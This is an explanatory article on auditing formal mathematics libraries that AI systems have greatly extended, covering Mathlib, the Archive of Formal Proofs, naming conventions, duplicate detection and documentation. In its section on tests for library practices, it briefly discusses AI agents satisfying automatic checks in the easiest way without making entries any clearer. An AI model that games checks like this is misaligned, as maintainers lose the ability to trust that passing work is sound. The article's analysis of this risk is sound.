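# Keeping AI-extended formal mathematics libraries readable to their human maintainers

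## Formal libraries and what it means to audit them

A formal mathematics library is a body of definitions, theorems and proofs written in a language precise enough for a computer program, called a proof assistant, to check every step. Lean, Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Mizar are among the best-known proof assistants, and mathematicians and computer scientists have spent years, in Mizar's case decades, building large libraries for them. Lean's main library is Mathlib, a community project that began in 2017.

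People built these libraries largely by hand and kept them usable through shared naming rules, written documentation, periodic reorganisation of old material and review of new contributions. Since 2025, AI systems have added formal mathematics faster than any group of people can read it. The proof assistant still checks all of it, but does not check whether a definition captures the idea its name suggests or whether anyone could repair the file in two years. To audit a library is to find out what its entries mean and how far one can rely on them, without having written it.

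### One theorem in Lean

Here is a complete Lean theorem, which expresses the fact that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
theorem even_add_even (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. It names the theorem, introduces two natural numbers `m` and `n`, assumes that each is even (the labels `hm` and `hn` let the proof refer to these hypotheses), and concludes `Even (m + n)`. The rest is the proof. It takes numbers `a` and `b` with m = a + a and n = b + b, and gives a + b as the number whose double is m + n. It then uses `omega`, a procedure for this kind of arithmetic, to complete the last step.

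Mathlib, rather than Lean itself, defines a number as `Even` when it equals r + r for some r. That definition uses addition, which has its own definition, and so on down to the natural numbers. Together these definitions form the statement's definition chain, and a reader's understanding of the theorem depends on all of them.

Commands such as `obtain` and `omega` are tactics, which Rothgang (2026), in *Introduction to Mathlib*, describes as programs that write proofs. They produce an expression in Lean's core language, which goes to the kernel, the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects finished proofs. Lean treats a statement as a type, in the programmer's sense, and a proof as an object of that type. In the example, the finished proof is a function that takes two numbers, with evidence that each is even, and returns evidence that their sum is even. The kernel works out the function's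 type and compares it with the statement. A faulty tactic may therefore fail to find a proof, but its mistakes should not get past the kernel unless Lean itself has a bug. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes one such bug, which let a bogus proof show up as checked and which Lean's developers have since patched.

An author who has not finished a proof can write `sorry` in its place. Lean then gives a warning but lets later theorems use the unfinished one as if it were proved. An axiom is a more permanent assumption, which Lean accepts without proof. Anyone can add one, so an author could declare Fermat's Last Theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line.

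The command `#print axioms` guards against both by tracing a theorem back through everything it uses and listing the assumptions it depends on. For a proof written in good faith, Rothgang advises checking that the list contains at most three names. `propext` makes two propositions equal when each implies the other. `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal in a quotient, as in arithmetic modulo n. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any nonempty collection. Any leftover `sorry` or private axiom appears in the list under a separate name.

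### The libraries and their sizes

Mathlib has grown quickly in recent years. *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics* (van Doorn, Ebner and Lewis, 2020) reports that in May 2020 it had 85 contributors and a little over 170,000 lines, excluding blank lines and comments. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of 1.9 million lines. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) reports 2.358 million lines and 254,173 declarations by late 2026. It counts only theorems, definitions, instances and types that an author wrote out. Rothgang's slides of August 2026 give higher figures, 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, because they include many that Lean generates automatically.

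Line counts are rough measures. When van Doorn (2025) announced in *2 million* that Mathlib had passed two million lines on 28 October 2025, another community member ran two counting programs over the library and its two side folders. One gave about 1.93 million lines, and both found only about 1.25 million lines of code, the rest being blank lines or comments.

Isabelle's counterpart is the Archive of Formal Proofs, which covers much computer science as well as mathematics. At the end of August 2026, its *Statistics* page listed 1,024 entries by 607 authors, with about 5.4 million lines. The figures for Mizar and Rocq date from 2025 and come from Baanen and colleagues. They call the Mizar Mathematical Library the oldest library of formal mathematics proper and perhaps the largest, since about half of the Archive's articles deal with particular algorithms. Rocq's Mathematical Components is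 far smaller, but the Rocq proofs of the four colour theorem and of the Feit–Thompson theorem on finite groups are landmarks of the field, and each is about as long as the library.

Tau Ceti and Lean Pool are two newer Lean libraries. Tau Ceti, which started in July 2026, is an AI-written library built on Mathlib. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) describes the library of that name, which gathers finished projects from many places and uses AI agents to keep them working. Of its 211 projects, people wrote 70, AI systems wrote 102, and 39 are mixed.

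| Library | Proof assistant | Lines | Date of count | Form | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | Lean | 2.36 million | late 2026 | integrated | Asher and Pellegrino |
| Archive of Formal Proofs | Isabelle | 5.42 million | August 2026 | 1,024 separate entries | Archive of Formal Proofs |
| Mizar Mathematical Library | Mizar | 3.7 million | 2025 | articles under central review | Baanen and colleagues |
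| Mathematical Components | Rocq | 0.15 million | 2025 | integrated | Baanen and colleagues |
| Tau Ceti | Lean | 6.5 million | late 2026 | AI-written, modelled on Mathlib | Asher and Pellegrino |
| Lean Pool | Lean | 3.23 million | September 2026 | 211 separate projects | Ilin |

The "Form" column matters more for an auditor than the number of lines. Mathlib is what Rothgang calls a monolithic library. All its parts have to fit together, because any part of mathematics may turn out to be useful with any other. Its community tries to keep one definition for each concept, at the most general level that works. For example, Mathlib doesn't define vector spaces separately, because a vector space is a module over a field and Mathlib already has modules.

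The Archive of Formal Proofs works more like a data repository. Eberl, one of its editors, explains in a 2025 talk, *The Archive of Formal Proofs*, that authors have a lot of freedom and that most entries are not used by any other entry. As a result, material is scattered and repeated. Eberl gives the example of results about polynomials in several variables, which are spread over half a dozen entries on other subjects, and nobody has found the time to move them where they belong. Lean Pool has the same form, and Rothgang notes that its projects may contain duplicate or even conflicting definitions. Mizar's library falls in between. It grows by articles, but review has been mandatory since 2006 and its maintainers have a tool that looks for duplicate lemmas.

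In an integrated library, a person can study the definition of a manifold once and then rely on it in every theorem about manifolds, but a mistake in that definition affects all of those theorems. In a collection, a mistake affects only its own entry and whatever imports it, but the reader has to study each entry's definitions separately. Neither form is plainly better for human audit, and AI systems are now adding to both.

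### How much AI systems have added

The Carleson project illustrates the pace before this change. It formalized a hard theorem about the convergence of Fourier series. According to Rothgang, 28 contributors wrote 35,000 to 40,000 lines for it. The project ran from June 2024 to August 2025, according to the timeline of the Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean.

By October 2025 the same timeline lists a solution to Erdős problem 707 with a "vibe-coded" Lean proof, meaning that a person told an AI system what to do and let it write the code. Much larger developments followed within months. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) concerns a result in quantum complexity theory. Between 7 March and 24 June 2026, that project produced 126,367 lines in 337 files, with no `sorry` and no axioms of its own. It merged 1,790 pull requests (proposed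 changes to a repository) in those 110 days, about sixteen a day.

A formal development of 1.2 million lines on Erdős's unit-distance problem, written by AI and people together, appeared in July 2026. The problem concerns ν(n), the largest possible number of pairs at distance exactly 1 among n points in the plane. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that ν(n) is at most n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C and all large n. The conjecture stood for 80 years until OpenAI found a construction that refutes it, as Morrison recounts in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*. The statement to be proved fits in a few lines, but the proof is about half as long as Mathlib.

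A month later, *FormaTheoria* (2026) reported that roughly seven months of work towards the classification of finite simple groups had produced more than 994,000 lines. The original proof is spread over a large and uneven literature, so much of the effort went into finding sources and reconciling their definitions.

The largest case so far is the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that the AI company Anthropic announced in September 2026. Its model Claude wrote the proof in about eleven days, starting on 7 August, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. The proof has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* puts it at over five times the size of Mathlib. People guided the mathematics only through occasional short instructions about what to do next. Some of the 13 million lines are boilerplate,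 so the count overstates the amount of mathematics. Even so, Mathlib grew by roughly 400,000 lines between late 2025 and late 2026, and the Fermat run produced that many about every eight hours.

Even without the proofs, an auditor has a great deal to read. By Eberl's breakdown, proofs make up about 60 per cent of the text in the Archive of Formal Proofs, statements of lemmas 20 per cent and definitions 10 per cent. The statements and definitions together come to some 1.6 million lines. Tau Ceti has 366,101 declarations. Spending one minute on each, without reading any proofs, would take one person about three years of full-time work, and the library would keep changing in the meantime.

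### Four questions about an entry

Successful compilation shows that a library is logically coherent, but van Doorn and colleagues observed in 2020 that coherence is only one of many properties one might want from a body of mathematics. They also wrote that once a result has been formalized, readers can be confident that the theorem "is stated correctly". That was reasonable when a person who knew the subject had written the statement and another had reviewed it, because the confidence came from those people. An AI-written entry may have had neither.

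It helps to ask separately whether an entry has a complete proof, whether its formal statement matches the accompanying informal claim, whether people can maintain it, and whether anyone understands it. The kernel and the axiom audit check the proof well. Four small lemmas show how an entry can pass that check and still fail one of the others.

Suppose a library contains this lemma, with a comment that presents it as a test for evenness:

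```lean
theorem even_of_bounds (n : ℕ) (h₁ : n < 3) (h₂ : 5 < n) : Even n := by
  omega
```

The kernel accepts the lemma, and no forbidden axiom appears. But no number is both less than 3 and greater than 5, so the lemma never applies. Any conclusion follows from contradictory hypotheses, so the author could have replaced `Even n` with 0 = 1 or the Riemann hypothesis. The contradiction is obvious in two lines, but in a research-level theorem the two hypotheses may be in different files, one of them inside the definition of a structure, and each may look reasonable by itself.

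A wrong definition is harder to spot, because the statement that uses it can look perfect:

```lean
def IsEven (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∃ k : ℚ, (n : ℚ) = k + k

theorem isEven_add (m n : ℕ) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by push_cast; linarith⟩
```

The author has let k range over the rational numbers, ℚ, instead of the natural numbers. Under this definition every number is even, including 7, since 7 = 7/2 + 7/2. The theorem `isEven_add` is true, and its proof follows the correct one almost step for step, but it establishes nothing about even numbers. Every later theorem that mentions `IsEven` inherits the mistake.

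Duplication can harm a library even when the duplicate theorem is true, faithfully stated and easy to follow, as with `even_add_even` from the start of this section. Mathlib already has this result as `Even.add`, which is more general and applies to any kind of object with a suitable addition. The duplicate gives maintainers one more thing to repair whenever the definition of `Even` changes, and gives later authors two names to choose from. One duplicate does very little harm, but thousands make a library hard to search and hard to change.

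For the last lemma, take the fact that 6 divides the product of any three consecutive natural numbers:

```lean
theorem six_dvd_consecutive (n : ℕ) : 6 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)
```

A person would argue that at least one of the three numbers is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3. A proof could instead split into 600 cases, one for each remainder of n on division by 600, and settle each by computation. That proof would be complete, and a reader could see at once what the theorem claims, but the file would not explain why it holds. If an update broke case 417, the person fixing it would have no argument to work from.

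This lemma does less damage than `isEven_add` because Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as interchangeable, a feature called proof irrelevance (van Doorn et al.). An ugly proof therefore cannot change the meaning of anything built on it, although a definition can. Someone who only wants to rely on a theorem can reasonably read definitions and statements first and leave most proofs to the kernel.

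A mismatch between a statement and its description can also occur outside toy examples, and it need not involve a mistake. Two Lean results go under nearly the same name, the falsity of the unit-distance conjecture. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*, on Reservoir, the public registry of Lean packages, shows that for every C there are arbitrarily large n, and sets of n points, with more than n^(1 + C/log log n) unit distances. This is the exact negation of what Erdős conjectured. The problem on Lean Eval, a public benchmark for formalization systems, asks for n^(1 + δ) with a fixed δ above zero. Since C/log log n eventually drops below any such δ as n grows, the Lean Eval version implies the other one, but the converse does not follow. The package's page points out this difference, which a reader could not tell from the names alone.

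For a single theorem like this, tools can reduce how much an auditor has to read. The accompanying Reservoir package, *erdos-unit-distance-comparator*, directs the auditor to one short file that defines the count of unit distances and states the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. A program called comparator then confirms that the full development proves exactly this statement, using only the three usual axioms. The auditor still has to judge whether the short file expresses Erdős's problem. Whole libraries usually have no such file, and the editors cannot always check the statements themselves. Eberl lists accurate formalization of the author's claims among the Archive's requirements, but adds that a lack of time and expertise makes it impossible to guarantee.

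Evidence on the maintainability of AI-written libraries is mixed. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, reviewed Anthropic's proof and judged that such artefacts are now "robust enough to be built upon". The proof does consist of many layers that rest on one another. It is less clear whether people could maintain it. Anthropic estimates that about 7 per cent of the non-boilerplate lines in the final proof are left over from failed early attempts.

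Asher and Pellegrino compared four AI-written Lean libraries with Mathlib and two smaller libraries that people review. In the AI-written libraries, 14 to 37 per cent of declarations were private, which means that no other file can use them, compared with 1 to 4 per cent in the others. The AI-written proofs also established more intermediate facts inside a single proof, with 0.81 to 3.22 per theorem against 0.21 to 0.64. Other proofs cannot reuse these facts, so anyone who needs one elsewhere has to prove it again. Part of this second difference may come from the libraries' purpose rather than from AI authorship, because Mathlib's own folder of one-off proofs, which people also review, has 0.89 per theorem. The folder's share of private declarations, though, is 3.3 per cent, within the range for the human-reviewed libraries. Asher and Pellegrino acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that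 these counts track what maintainers mean by quality.

Understanding is the hardest of the four to test for, because it is a property of people, not files. It also differs from interest. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich remarks that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, which is correct but not interesting. An auditor can leave judgments of interest to journals, but still has to ask whether anyone could explain the argument or would notice if its main definition were wrong.

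### Three tests for a practice

Library maintainers' practices, such as naming rules, documentation, refactoring and review, each serve one or more of these four purposes. These practices developed among people who mostly meant well and wrote slowly. Whether a practice still works when AI systems write most of the material depends on three things.

One test of a rule for library entries is whether a machine can enforce it. If only a person can check the rule, either the library will grow no faster than its reviewers can work, or people will stop following the rule without anyone noticing. Another test is whether a contributor can satisfy the rule without making the entry any easier to audit. Human authors who follow a convention usually understand its purpose and do more than it strictly requires. An AI agent that has to pass an automatic check may take the easiest way to pass it, so a library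 can meet all its own standards without becoming more readable to people. The last test is which errors remain when everyone follows the rule.

Lean Pool requires a finished project to contain no `sorry` and to introduce no axioms beyond the usual three. A machine can enforce these rules completely, on any number of lines, but they do nothing for the reader. A lemma with impossible hypotheses, a duplicate, a 600-case proof and a theorem about the wrong kind of evenness can all satisfy them, because the rules exclude only gaps in the proof. Ilin's archive therefore also requires the formal statement to correspond to the advertised contribution, which the Lean kernel cannot check.

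## Names, search and duplicate results

A Lean proof refers to earlier theorems by name, so a reader sees many names and few statements. Mathlib's contributor guide therefore sets a naming convention, under which authors build most theorem names from the statements by fixed rules. A reader who knows the rules can often work out a theorem's statement from its name, and an author can guess the name of a theorem that may already exist.

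### How Mathlib builds a name

Each common symbol has a fixed word: `add` for +, `mul` for ×, `lt` for <, `le` for ≤ and `dvd` for "divides". A few frequent combinations have their own words, such as `pos` for 0 < a and `nonneg` for 0 ≤ a. Theorem names leave out variables and put the conclusion first, followed by the hypotheses in order, each after the word `of`.

```lean
theorem lt_of_lt_of_le (hab : a < b) (hbc : b ≤ c) : a < c
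```

In the name `lt_of_lt_of_le`, `lt` stands for the conclusion a < c, `of_lt` for the hypothesis a < b, and `of_le` for the hypothesis b ≤ c. The reader has to infer that the inequalities form a chain, but few other useful theorems would fit the name. An older style listed only the hypotheses, so the reader had to work out the conclusion. A change to the Lean 2 library, *refactor(library/algebra/order): change strong order pair, adopt new naming conventions*, replaced `eq_le_trans` with `le_of_eq_of_le`, which puts the conclusion first.

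Mathlib's theorem that a × b ≤ a × c when b ≤ c and 0 ≤ a is named `mul_le_mul_of_nonneg_left`. The `mul_le_mul` part describes the conclusion, which compares two products, `of_nonneg` gives the condition on a, and `left` indicates that a multiplies on the left. The name omits b ≤ c because authors need to include only enough hypotheses to distinguish a theorem from similar ones, and readers would expect this conclusion to require b ≤ c.

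Capital letters show what kind of thing a name stands for. Types and propositions have a capital on every word, as in `TopologicalSpace` or `IsClosed`. Functions that return numbers, sets or other objects start with a small letter and have a capital on each later word. Theorem names join their parts with underscores, and a type loses its first capital inside one. Roblot (2023), in *Naming convention*, asked whether `RingEquiv.map_list_prod` was correct, given that `List` is a type, and another contributor confirmed that it was. `RingEquiv`, the part before the dot, is a namespace, which groups results about one subject and keeps its capitals.

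*A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) contains a name that uses most of these rules, `quality_ramaekersTuples_four_ge`. Here `ramaekersTuples` is a definition with its usual capitals, `four` is its argument, and `ge` stands for ≥. A reader can tell from the name that the quality of `ramaekersTuples 4` has a lower bound, but has to read the statement to learn that the bound is 9/8.

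People do not apply the naming rules perfectly. Gerbscheid (2025), in *Capitalization of LE/Le*, found both capitalizations in Mathlib, in `Ring.DimensionLEOne` and `Valuation.RankOne.rankLeOneStruct`. Li (2025) collected names such as `Sequence.isCauchy_of_const`, for the fact that a constant sequence is Cauchy. In these names, the word after `of` describes the sequence rather than a hypothesis. When Nuccio (2024), in *naming conventions*, tried to apply the rules, one of the examples on the convention's own page, `LT.lt`, seemed to break them.

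### One theorem, four kinds of label

Other systems label their theorems differently. Metamath, a proof system with very few rules, uses short abbreviations. Isabelle prefixes each theorem's name with the name of its theory, which is Isabelle's word for a source file. Mizar numbers the theorems in each article.

| System | Label | Fact |
|---|---|---|
| Lean (Mathlib) | `lt_of_lt_of_le` | a < b and b ≤ c give a < c |
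| Metamath | `ltletr` | the same, for real numbers |
| Isabelle | `Orderings.order_less_le_trans` | the same, for any suitable order |
| Mizar | `XXREAL_0:2` | a ≤ b and b ≤ c give a ≤ c |

Metamath's label shortens "less than", "less or equal" and "transitive" to six letters. It is quick to type for someone who knows the abbreviations, but a newcomer needs a list of them, and a text search for "transitive" will succeed only if the comment contains the word. In Isabelle, two theories can each have a lemma with the same short name, and the prefix distinguishes them. The built-in command `find_theorems` searches by name and by pattern, but only in loaded theories, so users may miss a result in a theory they haven't loaded. Nobody can guess a Mizar number, so an author has to search the statements or remember the number from earlier use.

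A number, however, cannot mislead readers about a theorem's statement, because it does not describe it. A library of Peano arithmetic gives its theorems both kinds of label. Its page *PA006L · theorem* has the tag PA006L, the name `lt_of_lt_of_le` and a one-line explanation in English. Readers may decide from the name that they don't need to open the page, but they must open it if they see only the tag.

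### Searching by pattern and by meaning

*Scaling mathlib* (Rothgang, 2025) lists the strict naming convention as one of several ways to find a lemma. Another is the tactic `exact?`, which looks for a library theorem that proves the current goal in one step. Loogle searches for theorems by pattern. A user could find the theorem above by entering `?a < ?b → ?b ≤ ?c → ?a < ?c`, where the question marks stand for anything. The user doesn't need to know any part of the theorem's name, but does need to know how Mathlib would express the fact.

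Search by meaning lets a user find a declaration without knowing its exact name. The search engine converts the user's ordinary sentence, and every declaration in the library, into lists of numbers, and returns the declarations whose lists are closest to the sentence's. *LeanSearch v2* (2026) describes several such engines. The original LeanSearch compares the query with a collection that pairs each formal statement with an informal version. LeanExplore combines meaning with keyword matches and links between declarations, and Lean Finder uses a model trained on artificial queries that imitate what users want to know. *Lean Finder* (2025) argues that older tools depend too much on exact names or goals and often fail "when naming conventions drift".

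Duplicate theorems make a library harder to search, for both programs and people. *Learning-assisted Theorem Proving with Millions of Lemmas* (2014) warned that when a library names many variants of one theorem, a program that selects useful lemmas may pick several of the variants and miss other results that the proof needs. A person who reads only the first ten hits can miss results in the same way. Duplicates also make search engines harder to evaluate. *Lean Finder V2* (2026) scores each engine by where it ranks one particular Mathlib declaration for each query, so an engine that returned an equivalent theorem under another name would get no credit for it.

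### Finding duplicates

To prevent some duplicates, the documentation of Mathlib's basic order file recommends ≤ and < over ≥ and >, so that each fact about an inequality needs only one version. A linter enforces this. Mathlib also gives some lemmas a second name on purpose. For example, the alias `LT.lt.trans_le` lets an author write `hab.trans_le hbc` instead of `lt_of_lt_of_le hab hbc`. A program that looks for duplicates has to ignore such aliases.

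Mathlib's own duplicate linter puts each statement into a standard form that ignores the order of the hypotheses and the names of the variables, and then looks for matches. Leßmann, Henniger and colleagues (2026), in *Hashing Theorems Modulo Rewrites and Binder Permutation Enables Equivalence Search*, built a tool that recognises more. Their example has two versions of one fact:

- for all m and n, if 0 < n, then if m divides n, m ≤ n;
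- for all n and m, if n = m × k for some k, and 0 < n, then m ≤ n.

The tool first replaces "m divides n" with its definition, n = m × k for some k. It then applies eight rewriting rules, including ones that turn nested ifs into a single list of hypotheses and split an "and" into its parts. The result is a graph in which the order of the hypotheses and the order of the two sides of an equation don't matter. The tool compares only graphs that share a computed signature, since comparing every pair in a large library would take too long. For each match, it constructs a proof that the two statements are equivalent, which the Lean kernel checks. The proof may not use either theorem, because any two statements already proved are trivially equivalent.

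Leßmann and colleagues ran the tool on 286,264 statements from Lean's core, its Batteries library and Mathlib, which took about half an hour. They found 1,747 redundant proofs, about 0.6 per cent of the statements. An automatic classification labelled 874 of these as deliberate variants, such as an equation and its mirror image, and left 873 for people to review. Nobody has checked the labels by hand.

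The comparison with Mathlib's linter used 1,742 pairs of independently proved theorems that the new tool had found. The linter caught 481 of them, or 27.6 per cent. It skipped 241 because its filters exclude certain names and one-line proofs, and it missed 1,020, about half of them because one statement had the sides of an equation or similar relation swapped. The linter's success rate on all duplicates is unknown because nobody knows how many there are. The new tool fully reproduced only 646 of the linter's 782 groups, although most of the pairs it missed were outside the material it searched.

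Neither program would catch `even_add_even`, the duplicate of `Even.add` in the previous section, because `Even.add` is more general and so the two statements are not equivalent. Leßmann and colleagues leave such special cases to future work. `exact?` should find this duplicate immediately, because `Even.add` proves `even_add_even` in one step. Duplicates inside proofs need a different method. Ghanbari's *Automatic Goal Clone Detection in Rocq* presents a tool that finds intermediate goals proved more than once in a development.

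A language model that can search the library may recognise duplicates that no fixed rule covers. *ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) describes a Mathlib pull request whose author had rebuilt a result about closed maps that the library already contained. The AI judge found the existing theorem and lowered the score, as did each of the other five models in every run. Over 218 declarations, the models preferred the version that Mathlib accepted to the first draft in 63.5 to 80.8 per cent of cases. These figures reflect judgements of general quality, not detection of duplicates, and a second run reversed between a fifth and nearly half of the verdicts.

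### Duplicates and names in AI-written libraries

Simple counts do not show that AI systems repeat theorems more often than people do. Asher and Pellegrino found that about 2 per cent of Mathlib's theorems appear twice, compared with 1 to 2 per cent in the four AI-written libraries they studied. They classed 1 per cent of names in Mathlib as ad hoc, and 0 to 4 per cent in the AI-written libraries. The highest share was in Atlas, which Meta published.

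In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) looked for results that Mathlib already had by running `exact?` on the theorems of three AI-written projects and counting those that a single Mathlib theorem could prove. The share was 2 per cent in their own project, and 4 and 5 per cent in the other two. Their own figure was bound to be low, because Mathlib contains very little numerical analysis. They also took pairs of results from two textbooks, where the later result depended on the earlier one, and checked whether the Lean proof of the later result named the earlier one. Fewer than half did, but repetition explained few of the 30 missing links they examined. In 24 of them the proof used a Mathlib lemma instead, and in 4 it proved the result again by another route.

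These figures may be low partly because agents now search before they write. In the workflow described in *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026), agents search both their own library and Mathlib before they state a claim. Of the library's 47,890 public declarations, 74.9 per cent are used by at least one other declaration. This is good evidence of reuse, but it doesn't rule out duplicates, since other declarations can use each of two copies of a lemma.

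Definitions look much worse than theorems in the one detailed expert review. Ilin and Nugent (2026), in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, had AI agents formalize Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a result in algebraic geometry. The expert judged that only one of the agents' 62 definitions was done properly. Two of the others, `sheafH0EquivSections` and `sheafH0NatIsoSections`, were essentially the same definition. Another, `sheafH_filtered_colimit_h1_sectionsFunctor`, repeated Mathlib's `sheafSections` and had nothing to do with the cohomology or filtered colimits in its name. The agent had apparently named it after the place where it needed the definition. Counting duplicate theorems would not have revealed these problems. This was a single project with models from spring 2026, so newer models may do better.

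The detectors would also miss a good deal in AI-written code. Leßmann and colleagues compared only theorems that are not private, and comparing theorem statements misses facts proved inside a longer proof. Private declarations and such inner facts are unusually common in the AI-written libraries that Asher and Pellegrino studied. Duplicates may not count as a fault in an archive of independent projects such as Lean Pool, which has grown to 406 projects and 14.9 million lines according to Ilin.

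### A correct name with a hidden hypothesis

Meek and colleagues found that AI systems often add hypotheses that the textbook does not have. One theorem on numerical methods, for example, acquired an extra bound on the size of a matrix. The naming convention does little to expose such additions. Suppose that an AI system needs the multiplication rule from earlier in this section and writes its own version:

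```lean
theorem Project.mul_le_mul_of_nonneg_left {a b c : ℝ}
    (h : b ≤ c) (ha : 0 ≤ a) (hb : 0 ≤ b) : a * b ≤ a * c :=
  mul_le_mul le_rfl h hb ha
```

The name follows the convention and matches Mathlib's, apart from the project's prefix. The theorem is true, but it has an extra hypothesis, 0 ≤ b. With a = 5, b = −3 and c = −2, Mathlib's theorem proves the conclusion −15 ≤ −10, but this version does not apply because b is negative. A reader who knows the convention would expect the stronger theorem. The name already omits b ≤ c for good reason, so the omission of 0 ≤ b does not alert the reader to the extra hypothesis.

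Automatic checks would mostly accept this. Baanen and colleagues describe linters for the form of names, such as one that rejects a repeated namespace, and this name passes them. They also describe a linter that reports unused variables, which often reveals an unnecessary hypothesis. Here the proof does use `hb`, because its author chose `mul_le_mul`, a more general lemma that requires it. A duplicate detector that looks for equivalent statements would not match this theorem with Mathlib's stronger version. `exact?` should find that version, but for a theorem new to the library there would be none to find.

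A program could check names against statements more thoroughly than these linters do. It could require every word in a name to correspond to something in the statement, and everything after `of` to match a hypothesis. The second rule would catch `isCauchy_of_const`. The program could not require every hypothesis to appear in the name, because Mathlib's own `mul_le_mul_of_nonneg_left` would then fail. Matching words also would not catch a bad definition. The theorem `isEven_add` from the previous section has a good name, but its `IsEven` is true of every number.

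Another approach is to generate a name from the statement and compare it with the one the author chose. Nie, Palmskog and colleagues (2021), in *Roosterize*, trained a neural network to suggest lemma names for Coq, partly because hand-written rules miss conventions that nobody has written down. *Deep Generation of Coq Lemma Names Using Elaborated Terms* (2020) reports the best results from a model that reads both the text of the statement and a shortened form of Coq's internal representation of it. Such a model could flag unusual names. But it learns from names that people chose, and people also leave hypotheses out of names, so it might well suggest the same name whether or not the lemma assumes `hb`.

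A machine can enforce the form of a name at any scale, but an AI system can satisfy that check without making the theorem any clearer. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) shows how easily this becomes routine, since it instructs an agent to rename ad hoc declarations to fit Mathlib's conventions without changing any statement. The renaming makes a library easier to search, but it also removes clumsy names that would prompt a reader to look at the statement. Duplicate checks have a similar weakness. If an author adds a needless hypothesis to a copied theorem, the new statement is no longer equivalent to the original, so an equivalence check will not flag it as a duplicate.

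### Do guessable names still matter?

If people and agents find lemmas by describing them, guessable names may no longer be worth the effort. Ilin and Nugent take a similar view of libraries searched by agents, arguing that these can still be useful with too many specific lemmas and definitions because an agent can sift through the excess. They do not extend this to Mathlib, whose human users need a smaller and more carefully chosen set of theorems. Preparing names for people also takes time. *MathlibLemma* (2026) describes how its team cleaned up the names and proofs of six AI-generated lemmas by hand before submitting them to Mathlib. Mathlib merged three and rejected one as redundant, and the team did not pursue the other two, so cleaning up the names was not enough to show that the library needed the lemmas.

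Agents still guess names. The instructions in *AIProver* (2026) list invented lemma names first among three mistakes that cause most failures, and tell the agent to search instead. A wrong guess can still be useful if the library's names follow a consistent pattern. *VERITAS* (2026) describes a prover that splits a nonexistent name into words and uses them to search 176,873 real names. In a trial on ten theorems, the model then used one of the suggested names in 23 of 32 cases. Such a search would not work with Mizar's numbers, which contain no words. *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (2026) argues that language models rely heavily on readable names, and cites a study of ordinary programming in which renaming variables made models perform worse.

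Names still help people find theorems, though they matter less for this than they did. They matter more for reading proofs. A search engine can lead an auditor to `lt_of_lt_of_le`, but an auditor reading a proof with forty lemma names does not want to run forty searches. Lean's editor can display each statement on request, which makes unfamiliar names bearable but slows the reader down. Consistent names let a person follow the outline of an argument and choose which statements to open. A name is no substitute for the statement when the auditor intends to rely on a theorem, especially in an AI-written library, where an agent may have tidied the name without anyone checking the hypotheses.

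## Documentation and informal explanation

A theorem's name has room for only a few words, but the comments and longer texts around the code can state every hypothesis, explain why an author chose one definition over another, and outline a proof in ordinary language. Library maintainers have long asked people to write them, and AI systems can now produce them in any quantity. But Lean ignores comments when it checks a proof, so a false comment does not stop a file from compiling.

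### From single comments to web pages

The smallest piece of documentation is the doc string, a comment directly above a declaration. Many editors display it when the reader hovers over the declaration's name anywhere in the library. Van Doorn and colleagues describe how, by 2020, Mathlib required a doc string on every definition and enforced the rule with a linter called `doc_blame`. Missing doc strings were the most common linter error in proposed changes.

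The Lean 3 version of mathlib did not require documentation comments on theorems, because van Doorn and colleagues regarded a theorem's statement as a full account of it. They judged that writing and updating comments for thousands of simple lemmas would take more effort than it was worth, though they encouraged comments on important theorems and on those with unusual names or statements. The library had a linter for undocumented theorems, but it did not run by default.

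The summary at the top of a source file describes the theory in the file, justifies its design and explains how to use it. Around October 2020, the mathlib change *linting for copyright, imports, module docstrings, line length* added an automatic check for missing summaries. It listed the files that already lacked one as exceptions, so that contributors could fix them gradually. Mathlib's current linter warns if anything other than a summary directly follows the imports. Baanen and colleagues confirm that by 2025 the rule covered every file except those that contain only imports. For decisions that affect dozens of files, Mathlib has library notes, which are named texts that any comment can cite.

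A program generates Mathlib's reference website from the compiled library. In the 2020 version, it loaded all of Mathlib and extracted each declaration's name, statement, doc string and location. The formal statement on a page therefore always matches the code it was built from, but the doc string below it may not. In *Module references in comments*, Broshi (2025) pointed out that some of Mathlib's comments refer to files that no longer exist.

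Newer linters extend these checks but don't assess what the comments say. Mathlib's *The "DocString" style linter* checks formatting and flags empty comments, and another Mathlib linter requires a non-empty comment on every tactic. Most declarations still have no comment. Mathlib Graph's *A Graph of Formal Mathematics* gives about 43,000 doc strings for 738,000 declarations. The declaration count probably includes many items that Lean generates itself, since Mathlib's documentation index has only 404,440 entries, according to *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (2026). Even if we count only those entries, about one in ten would have a comment.

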